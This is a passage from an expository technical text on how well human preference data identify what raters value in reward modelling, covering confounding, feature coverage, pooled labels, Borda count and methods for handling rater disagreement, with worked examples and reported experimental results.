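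Random recording errors also have little effect on how accurately a reward model picks the preferred response, which is the usual measure of its quality. Suppose that 73% of raters prefer one response, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1, and that one label in ten is reversed. The recorded share is then $0.9 \times 73\% + 0.1 \times 27\% \approx 68\%$, which implies a lead of only 0.77, but the same response still wins. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train reward models, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

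Raters' inconsistency with themselves is harder to correct because it doesn't push ratings equally in both directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added balanced noise, removing them should have changed the results much less.

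### People who write the prompts they rate

Many companies collect preferences from people who type a question, receive two answers and pick one, so the rater influences which answers are compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Expertise is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the answers raters see and how they judge them.

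An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose experts are 10% of the population, and 80% of experts but only 30% of other people would prefer a technical answer to a plain one. Overall, $0.1 \times 80\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 35\%$ would prefer the technical answer. But suppose 9% of experts and 1% of the others ask the question. Half of those who ask are then experts, so the technical answer wins 55% of the recorded comparisons. Collecting more data in the same way would make the developer more certain of the 55% without correcting the error.

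If the developer knows who is an expert, there is a remedy. Let $C$ be the rater's expertise. The three conditions now need to hold only within each group, and the developer can weight the groups by their true size:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \sum_c P(C = c)\, \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y', C = c].$$

This recovers the 35%, but it requires coverage within each group, so some non-experts must have rated the specialised question. $C$ must also include everything that links raters' prompts to their tastes, and a form that collects age and occupation is unlikely to capture all of that.

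The 55% figure correctly estimates what people who ask this question would prefer, provided that the system chose the responses without regard to who was asking. A company whose future users resemble its raters may want this estimate. The figure misleads when the developer applies it to everyone, or to a product in which other people start asking specialised questions.

The link between prompts and tastes can even be useful. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the combined preferences of all PRISM participants and another that adapted to each participant. Participants preferred both to a model without this training, but the personalised model did only slightly better than the combined one. The researchers observe that people with different tastes tend to ask different things, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn which style suits which kind of prompt.

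In PRISM, the replies that participants compared in later turns also depended on their earlier ratings. Participants rated replies from up to four models in the opening turn, and the system then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Somebody who likes cautious answers would therefore tend to compare two cautious answers in later turns, and analysts who treat those turns as a random sample of raters would overlook this.

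People may also choose whether to rate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on what the label would have been. Users who vote only when an answer annoys them would violate that assumption. According to the paper, no method can then guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information.

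### Features in place of whole texts

Literal coverage cannot be met in practice, because it would require every possible prompt to appear with every possible pair of responses. A real dataset contains a tiny selection of texts, usually with one rater for each comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace coverage with a condition on the features of the texts. They assume that a function $g^X$ extracts the relevant features of the prompt, $z^X = g^X(x)$, and that another function, $g^T$, extracts those of a response in the context of its prompt, $z^T = g^T(x, y)$. These features are latent, meaning that the dataset does not list them.

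The substitute has two parts. Latent sufficiency means that texts affect a rater's reward only through these features, so that two responses with the same features deserve the same reward. Latent coverage means that every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses has some chance of occurring. Together with consistency and no confounding, they give

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T\big].$$

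We can therefore predict the rating of an unseen pair from other pairs that have the same features.

Suppose the only features that matter in an answer to the South African question are whether it gives the right name, whether it advises checking a source, and whether it is long. There are then $2^3 = 8$ kinds of answer and 28 pairs of different kinds, which a modest dataset could cover. To predict how raters would judge a long answer that names Zuma and recommends a source, we would look at how they judged other long, wrong answers that recommend sources. But with 20 such features, there would be more than a million kinds of answer.

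Features of the prompt matter even though both responses share them, because they can change what makes a response good. A good summary is shorter than a good story, so the value of brevity depends on the task. If all the short responses in a dataset were summaries, we could not learn from it how raters judge stories that are short.

The harder problem is that nobody has a complete list of the features raters care about. If raters value courtesy and the list omits it, answers that match on every listed feature will get different labels, and the predicted average will depend on how many courteous answers the dataset contains. A reward model learns its own features from the text, but these may only correlate with what raters value.

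### Two experiments on missing combinations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when features rarely vary independently, using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated a rater whose reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. This rater chose the response with the higher reward and broke ties at random. They trained the reward models on the texts and the choices, but not the scores.

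The researchers assembled four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, which differed in how strongly a response's lead in truthfulness correlated with its lead in following instructions. They trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models on embeddings (numerical representations of the texts) from the language model Llama-3-8B. They tested each model on new comparisons like those in training and on comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

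| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on conflicting comparisons but by only 1.7 on similar ones. A developer who checked the reward model on held-out data from the same source would have seen little sign of the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

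This happens because few training examples can separate the two features. If the leads followed a bell-shaped distribution, the share of comparisons in which they conflict would be $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is 50% when $\rho = 0$ and about 14% when $\rho = 0.9$. In the remaining comparisons, any positive weights on the two features predict the same winner. Every training set still contained some conflicting pairs, so latent coverage held and unlimited data would have solved the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe it as a statistical difficulty and not a failure of identification.

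Their other experiment simulated people who write their own prompts. It used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which one set of conversations is labeled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The prompts in the two sets are quite different. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the other objective to each set, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could pair either objective with either kind of prompt. The share of training examples whose objective matched their prompt type ranged from 50%, where the two were unrelated, to 100%, as in the original dataset. Each training set had 30,000 examples.

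They compared three reward models, all of which were given the rater's objective. The base model took the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model computed shared features from the text and passed them to a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared features, and its training penalised features that made this prediction easy. This was meant to discard information about the type of prompt while keeping whatever affects raters' choices. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as harmlessness judgments of ordinary requests for help.

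| Matched examples in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When objective and prompt type always matched in the training data, all three models scored between 64% and 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The adversarial model did slightly worse than the other two on mismatched cases, which is unsurprising because changing the architecture can't make up for examples missing from the data. Making 10% of the examples mismatched, or about 3,000 comparisons, raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 58.9%, while the base model gained only one point. With 80% mismatched, the adversarial model was 4.6 points ahead of the base model.

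The researchers gave the models each rater's objective, so these results concern missing coverage within each group more than hidden confounding. Developers usually don't know raters' objectives, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. The labels for mismatched cases were synthetic, so the table measures how well the models recovered an artificial standard, not what people with the other objective would have chosen.

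### Which preferences a dataset can measure

Real datasets don't come with a list of features, so to check their coverage we need a way to find out how the responses differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this, called WIMHF, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They distinguish measurable preferences, which concern features that vary between the two responses in a pair, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict the raters' choices. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, we can't learn from the labels whether raters prefer secular or traditional answers.

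WIMHF starts from the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, represents each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model then reads examples in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature on new examples. These steps need no preference labels. A regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

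The features capture much of what is predictable in raters' choices. Across seven datasets, predictions from the features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where raters had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

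The method reveals a large difference between PRISM and Community Alignment, another dataset of preferences from many countries. Participants in both received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the subject. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model asked to write four responses with diverse values. They were fairly uniform in style but differed in substance, for instance in whether they discussed social justice or took an optimistic view.

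Movva and colleagues could therefore estimate from PRISM that declining to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. PRISM offers much less evidence about which values people want a response to express. Using more models did not produce more of the variety that the instruction was meant to elicit.

Community Alignment also has gaps. Responses that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when a user asks about it. In terms of latent coverage, the dataset has too few examples where the prompt calls for sustainability and the response discusses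 it.

WIMHF can show that a feature varies, but not that it varies independently of other features. If formal responses were always long, formality and length would both appear among the measurable preferences, but the labels would not separate their effects on raters' choices. Movva and colleagues also caution that the features they find are correlated with raters' choices and may not cause them.

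### Separating what raters value from what accompanies it

Several recent papers try to recover the features that matter even when they appear alongside irrelevant ones. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove this is possible under certain assumptions. In their first setting, the developer observes a stand-in for the irrelevant feature, such as a response's length. If the stand-in takes at least two values and changes the distribution of everything related to it, the data determine the remaining features up to a reversible recoding.

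Under that theorem, a feature is irrelevant if it is statistically related to the stand-in. Complete answers tend to be longer, so a method that removed everything related to length would also remove completeness, which raters value. The theorem guarantees a separation, but the developer still has to choose a stand-in that isn't related to anything worthwhile.

Another theorem needs no stand-in and relies instead on differences among raters. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the features, and that the features and the raters' weights vary enough. If every rater responds to all the relevant features, and no irrelevant feature influences all of them, then the relevant features are the ones that the raters share. The theorem would not help with a bias that every rater has. If they all liked confident language, for example, that would be indistinguishable from a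 shared liking for quality.

Ng and colleagues tested the version with a stand-in on question-and-answer data in which they had added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred responses. They then varied how often the phrase accompanied the better answer. Their model's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary reward model's dropped to 47%, about the same as guessing. In a similar test with product reviews, the lowest figures were 60% and 31%. In both tests the researchers had added the bias themselves and knew what to look for.

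*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise splits features into relevant and spurious ones. It reports better accuracy in mathematical reasoning and open-ended dialogue without needing labels for the spurious features. It assumes the two kinds can be separated, and leaves stronger identification guarantees to future work.

Asking raters for their reasons adds information that their choices lack. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so a preference for size or for colour would explain the choices equally well. They attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method splits the representation of the robot's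 behaviour into a part that aligns with the embedding of the reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the model to predict the choice from the aligned part.

After they swapped the colours, a standard reward model trained on the picking task identified the better behaviour 54% of the time. The best version of their method, trained on picking and placing together, did so 82% of the time, and 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. A program generated both the choices and the reasons, so every reason was true. Human reasons are less dependable, since Wu's participants justified choices they had never made.

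### What survives when a condition fails

A failed condition doesn't always make the data useless. Suppose that a developer could sample raters from only 70% of the population, perhaps because the rest speak other languages, and that 60% of the people in the sampled part approve of a response. They make up $0.7 \times 60\% = 42\%$ of the population. If nobody in the remaining 30% approves, overall approval is 42%, and if all of them do, it is 72%. In general, if a share $s$ of the population was open to sampling and a share $p$ of that part approves, then

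$$sp \;\le\; \text{overall approval} \;\le\; sp + (1 - s).$$

The width of this range is $1 - s$, the share of people whom the developer couldn't sample. More ratings from the 70% who can be sampled would make the 60% estimate more precise but would never narrow the range below 30 percentage points. The developer can't tell whether most people approve, because the range includes 50%. If approval in the sampled part were 80%, the range would be 56% to 86%, and most people would approve even if everyone in the other 30% disapproved.

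The developer can narrow the range by making a further assumption, and a stronger assumption narrows it more. If approval is 60% in the sampled part and within 20 points of that in the unsampled part, overall approval lies between 54% and 66%. Reporting the assumption with the range lets readers who doubt the 20-point limit substitute their own.

The same arithmetic shows that self-written prompts reveal little about people who did not write them. In the medical example, only 1.8% of the population ever asked the specialised question, and 55% of those who asked preferred the technical answer. Without any assumption about the other 98.2%, the share of the whole population that would prefer it could be anything from 1% to 99%.

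### What can replace the conditions

The three conditions are sufficient for identification but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly allocating prompts and responses to a representative group of people as the gold standard. If medical experts and other people are randomly assigned questions from the same pool, expertise doesn't affect which questions they see, so the developer can estimate the average preference without recording who is an expert. Experts and others may still disagree, and a later section covers the differences lost in averaging. Randomisation doesn't provide coverage, since randomly assigning only polite responses gives no information about rude ones. Raters may also judge responses to their own questions differently from responses to questions they would never have asked.

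A model of how people choose can predict the results of comparisons that raters never made. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, ratings of $A$ against $B$ and of $A'$ against $B$ determine what fraction of raters would prefer $A'$ to $A$. If reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, the developer needs enough variation in those features to estimate 20 weights, rather than examples of a million kinds of response. These predictions depend on the model being accurate, and raters have not made the comparisons that would test it.

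*Causal Foundation Models* mentions another approach, the front-door setting. Researchers can tolerate a hidden confounder there because they observe an intermediate step that carries the whole effect and that the confounder doesn't influence directly. It is hard to think of such a step between reading a response and judging it.

Combining several sources of data is more promising for ratings, because a feature that accompanies quality in one source may not do so in another. In Hwang and colleagues' robot tasks, for example, the larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. In a version with camera images as input, reward models trained on a single task and tested with swapped colours were right 5% to 61% of the time, depending on the task. One model trained on all four tasks, without any stated reasons, was right 53% to 87% of the time.

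## What is lost when ratings are pooled

Random allocation of comparisons lets a developer estimate what share of raters prefer one response to another, but the share does not show how preferences are distributed among people. Suppose 1,000 raters compare a formal and a friendly reply to the South African question, both naming Cyril Ramaphosa, and 500 choose each. The raters may form two camps, one that would always choose the formal reply and one that would always choose the friendly one. They may all be alike, with preferences that change from moment to moment. Or they may have no preference and have picked a reply only because the form required a choice.

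The best response to split labels depends on why they are split. If raters fall into two camps, the developer might adapt the style to the user. If individual raters are inconsistent, the developer can average out the noise. If nobody has a preference, it would be more useful to ask about something else, or to let the assistant check what the user wants. But reward models are usually trained on pooled labels, which combine many raters' labels without recording who gave which, and pooled labels look the same in all three cases.

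### What pooled labels determine

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much pooled labels leave open. Take a single comparison and let rater $i$'s lean, $m_i$, be the probability that the rater really prefers the first response minus the probability that the rater really prefers the second. It runs from $-1$ to $1$. Three numbers then describe the population:

- the average lean, $\bar m$, which gives the overall direction of preference
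- persistent disagreement, $\tau$, which is the variance of the lean from one rater to another
- hidden ties, $\alpha$, the average probability that a rater has no strict preference.

If raters without a preference choose by tossing a fair coin, the share of labels for the first response is $(1 + \bar m)/2$. The share therefore fixes $\bar m$. It restricts the other two numbers only to the region

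$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\bar m|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \bar m^2.$$

The limits arise because a rater who has no preference 30% of the time can't lean more than 0.7 in either direction. Averaging this limit over raters caps both the overall lean and the spread around it. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every point in the region is possible, so no analysis of the same labels could shrink the region.

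With a 50–50 split, the average lean $\bar m$ is 0, and persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 1. A 60–40 split, with an average lean of 0.2, narrows this range only slightly. Hidden ties could make up as much as 80% of answers, and persistent disagreement could be as high as 0.96. At 95–5 these limits fall to 10% and 0.19, so the ambiguity matters most where raters are closely divided. If two populations produce the same split but call for different actions, any test based on pooled labels alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

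Raters with no preference may not choose between replies as evenly as a fair coin would. Suppose that 30% of raters prefer the formal reply, 30% prefer the friendly one and 40% have no preference, but three quarters of this last group pick the friendly reply because it is longer. The friendly reply then wins 60% of the labels, which wrongly suggests that raters prefer it on average, when those with a preference are evenly split.

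### Repeat questions and an abstain option

Two changes to the way developers collect labels recover the missing numbers. One is to put the same comparison to the same rater twice, and the other is to let raters decline to choose. The three explanations of the 50–50 split then give different results:

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who abstain if allowed |
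|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fickle preferences | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| No preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Repeats measure persistent disagreement through a simple formula. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different raters disagree about a comparison, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. Then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}}).$$

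If different raters disagree 50% of the time and the same rater, asked twice, gives a different answer 20% of the time, persistent disagreement is $2 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.6$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between raters.

An $\alpha$ of 0.6 still fits more than one population. Raters could form two equal camps whose members follow their camp's preference 89% of the time. Or 60% of raters could always give the same answer, half on each side, while the other 40% choose at random. The repeats show that hidden ties account for at most 40% of answers, since $\alpha$ can't exceed $1 - \tau$ when the split is even. Letting raters abstain would give the exact figure.

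Under the formula, the same agreement rate can also correspond to very different levels of persistent disagreement. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. Average persistent disagreement would have been 0.54 if each rater had been perfectly consistent, and 0 if each had disagreed with themselves as often as with their colleagues.

The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's stable tendencies, which is false if raters remember their first answer. Suppose everyone chooses at random but, when asked again, remembers and repeats their first answer a fifth of the time. Raters then contradict themselves on only 40% of repeats, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.2 when there is none. A longer gap between the two answers reduces this error, but people's settled opinions may also change in the meantime.

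The abstain option measures hidden ties only if raters abstain exactly when they have no preference, and some may use it to avoid a hard decision. An abstention can also mean that the rater finds the responses equally good, refuses to judge them, or can't weigh their different merits against each other. Persistent disagreement may likewise come from different values or only from different readings of the instructions.

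The researchers tested their method on synthetic data built from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated three kinds of comparison, where the right response was to average out noise, personalise or ask further questions, and gave all three the same overall splits. A rule that used only pooled labels did little better than guessing, even with 512 labels per comparison. Adding repeats showed when to personalise, and adding abstentions showed when to ask further questions, but only using both reliably separated all three kinds. These results confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about how real raters behave.

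Another obstacle is the number of labels needed. For the simulation's values, the paper's general guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 pooled labels to classify one comparison correctly with 95% probability. The guarantee is very conservative, since the simulation used at most 64 repeats, but many datasets have only one label per comparison. A developer can still estimate the average persistent disagreement across a dataset by randomly sampling comparisons, asking the original rater again and one new rater about each, and applying the formula to the two overall disagreement rates.

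### How a single reward settles disagreements

If a developer fits one reward to raters who disagree, the fitting procedure has to reconcile them somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the comparison set:

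$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the developer draws the responses to compare, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters' choices that go to $y$.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, a small change in any response's score $r(y)$ no longer reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

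$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$, so the best fit matches each response's predicted average to its actual average. Because the predicted average rises with $r(y)$, the response with the higher Borda count must get the higher score. This assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO likewise raises a response's probability, relative to the starting policy, by more if the response has a higher Borda count.

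Borda count ranks responses in order of reward if all raters share one reward function, because a response with a higher reward is then more likely to be preferred to any given alternative. When raters differ, the natural standard is the average of their rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count still gives the same ranking as average reward if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide raters much more than others.

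One example is a college-admissions chatbot used mostly by students from high-income families. Most of these students would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the few who need it, the information may decide whether they can afford college. Comparisons record which answer each student prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant.

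Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. All raters give the first of two responses a reward of 0.5. Ninety per cent give the second a reward of 1, but the remaining 10% find it offensive and give it $-10$. The second response wins 56% of comparisons with the first, although its average reward is $-0.1$, compared with 0.5 for the first.

Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training the reward model, which discards even the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a unanimous one.

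### How the sampled alternatives change the ranking

The distribution $D$ in the definition of Borda count describes the developer's sampling procedure and has nothing to do with what raters want. Shirali and colleagues illustrate its influence with two equally large groups of raters and three responses. Within each group, raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards:

| Response | First group | Second group | Average |
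|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first group strongly prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the second strongly prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, so overall $y_2$ beats $y_1$ only 50.2% of the time. Against $y_3$, however, $y_1$ wins 57.5% of the time and $y_2$ only 52.0%. The more often $y_3$ appears in comparisons, the more this difference helps $y_1$.

Suppose that $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common. If $y_3$ makes up 0.02 of the sampled responses, $y_2$ has the higher Borda count, by 50.14% to 50.05%. If the share of $y_3$ rises to 0.04, $y_1$ has the higher count, by 50.20% to 50.18%. The order reverses even though no rater's preferences have changed, and unlimited labels would not prevent this.

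These margins are tiny, and a policy trained on either dataset would treat $y_1$ and $y_2$ almost alike. The gap is larger when the three responses are equally common: $y_1$ leads by 52.4% to 50.7%, and its fitted score is higher by about 0.07. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, training on these scores would roughly double the probability of $y_1$ relative to $y_2$. Training on the average reward would instead multiply the probability of $y_2$ relative to $y_1$ by about 150.

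The ranking also depends on how carefully raters choose. If the three responses are equally common and every difference in reward has half its usual effect on raters' choices, $y_2$ ranks first again, although the order of the average rewards is unchanged.

To see whether such reversals occur outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as competing responses and estimated a reward for each option in each political group. Changing how often the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. Participants chose answers about themselves and never compared the options in pairs, so the analysis depends on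 the model that turned their answers into rewards.

Language models make the problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. If a developer samples ten responses and eight are paraphrases of one another, a response's Borda count mostly reflects how it compares with that one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other sampled response, so near-duplicates share their weight. The ranking still depends on how the developer chooses to measure closeness.

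### Why pooled labels cannot give the average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no loss function or other method can always recover the average reward from the same data, even with unlimited comparisons, because populations with different average rewards can produce identical labels.

For example, suppose that every rater chooses $y$ over $y'$ 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of $y$ is then 0.20 higher on average. In another population, 90% of raters choose $y$ 61.1% of the time and the other 10% choose it 0.1% of the time. The reward of $y$ is 0.45 higher for the majority but 6.9 lower for the minority, so it is 0.28 lower on average. Raters choose $y$ 55% of the time overall in both populations, so a developer with only pooled labels could not tell which response has the higher average reward.

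Shirali and colleagues prove a related result for any number of responses and any model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards. They start with an arbitrary population and add people who are indifferent between all responses, until only one person in $\gamma$ belongs to the original group. They also multiply the original raters' rewards by $\gamma$, which keeps the average reward the same. As $\gamma$ grows, nearly every label comes from an indifferent person, and the data approach a series of coin tosses whatever the original ranking was. A learning method that uses only a fixed number of labels therefore can't do better than guess the ranking.

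A developer can learn something about disagreement from pooled labels by assuming what form the disagreement takes. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. One version assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and estimates its mean and variance. A divisive response gets a high variance because its win rates against both weak and strong opponents are closer to 50–50 than its mean score would suggest. These estimates come from combining many comparisons under the assumed shape, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

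They tested this method on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, but removed the record of which quality each label judged, so that this became a hidden difference between ratings. Hidden differences accounted for an estimated 11% of the variation in scores when the bell-curve model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 23% when it was trained on the harmlessness labels alone, and 47% when it was trained on both.

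The spread of scores also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A version of the new model that judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution did so for 13%. This version was correct on 66% of ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68% for the standard reward model.

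### What linked labels add

Developers can learn more by recording which labels came from the same person, even if they know nothing else about that person. Shirali and colleagues show how two labels per rater improve the estimate of the average reward. Let $\Delta_i$ be the lead of one response over another for rater $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ its average. The share of raters' choices that go to the leading response is approximately

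$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i),$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the sigmoid function, which is negative when the lead is positive. Disagreement therefore pulls the share towards 50%. If half the raters have a lead of 0 and the other half a lead of 2, the average lead is 1, but the response wins only 69% of the time instead of 73%. A standard reward model would infer a lead of 0.8.

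To correct this, the developer needs the variance of $\Delta_i$, which typical estimators can't obtain from pooled labels. With two labels from each rater, the developer can train a model to predict how often the same person makes both of two given choices. The developer can then apply the model to the same comparison twice to estimate how much raters differ in their chance of choosing a response. Raters don't need to judge any comparison twice if the model generalises well from pairs of different comparisons.

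In a small simulation with three types of raters, ordinary DPO favoured responses that suited the middle type. The policy with the highest average reward favoured the responses on either side, as did the corrected version of DPO. But the correction is an approximation that becomes less accurate as raters' differences grow.

If somebody from every group labels every comparison, developers can recover the average reward exactly, at least under the Bradley–Terry model. They do so by keeping only the unanimous verdicts. Suppose there are two groups, for whom $y$ leads by $a$ and $b$. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours $y$ are

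$$\frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = e^{a+b},$$

so they depend only on the sum of the leads, which is twice the average. The price is that the developer throws away every comparison on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three groups if the developer wants to train the policy directly, as DPO does, and converge on the right answer.

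Researchers compared pooled labels with unanimous ones on HH-RLHF, using three simulated groups of raters that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on pooled labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one trained on unanimous labels on 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get the unanimous labels, the researchers sampled the three groups' choices repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with people. It is more practical to fit a separate reward model for each group and average the scores, although this requires knowing which group each rater belongs to.

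### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that hidden groups can be detected even if each rater makes only one choice, as long as it is among three responses. They assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or formality, and ask whether the data determine how these weights are distributed in the population.

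When ratings are pooled, comparisons of two responses can fail to distinguish disagreement among raters from indifference. If half the raters have one set of weights for the responses' features and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

Suppose raters choose the best of a short, a medium and a long response, with lengths scored as $-1$, 0 and 1. Half the raters give length a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of $-3$. The first half almost always choose the long response and the second half the short one, so only 5% of all raters choose the medium one. If everyone were indifferent to length, 33% would choose it. The three-way choice therefore distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one, even though the two give identical results for every pair.

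Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to extend this to any distribution of weights. If the features vary enough and there are enough raters, one choice from each person among three options determines the whole distribution. Halpern and colleagues report that two pairwise comparisons per person can also be enough under suitable conditions. Both results depend on an accurate list of the features raters care about.

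The distribution of weights does not show which rater belongs to which group. Chidambaram and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates this from several labels per rater. It starts with several copies of the language model, one for each assumed group. It estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group from all their choices, then trains each copy mainly on the choices of raters who probably belong to its group. Repeating these steps improves both the grouping and the models. The method assumes that raters in every group receive the same mix of prompts, so it would be unreliable for people who write their own.

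### The case for pooling

A developer who fully understands how raters differ may still need a single policy, because a user's group is often unknown and adapting to each user may be undesirable on questions of fact or safety. The developer then needs a rule for combining conflicting preferences, and Borda count has advantages over the obvious alternatives.

It tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups of readers, who give these rewards to summaries:

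| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary narrowly beats each of the others and has the highest Borda count, although its average reward is the lowest. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But a long summary is worth nothing to two of the three groups, and a developer might reasonably prefer an answer that everyone finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues point out that maximising the average reward does not distinguish between a response worth 2 to everybody and one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest.

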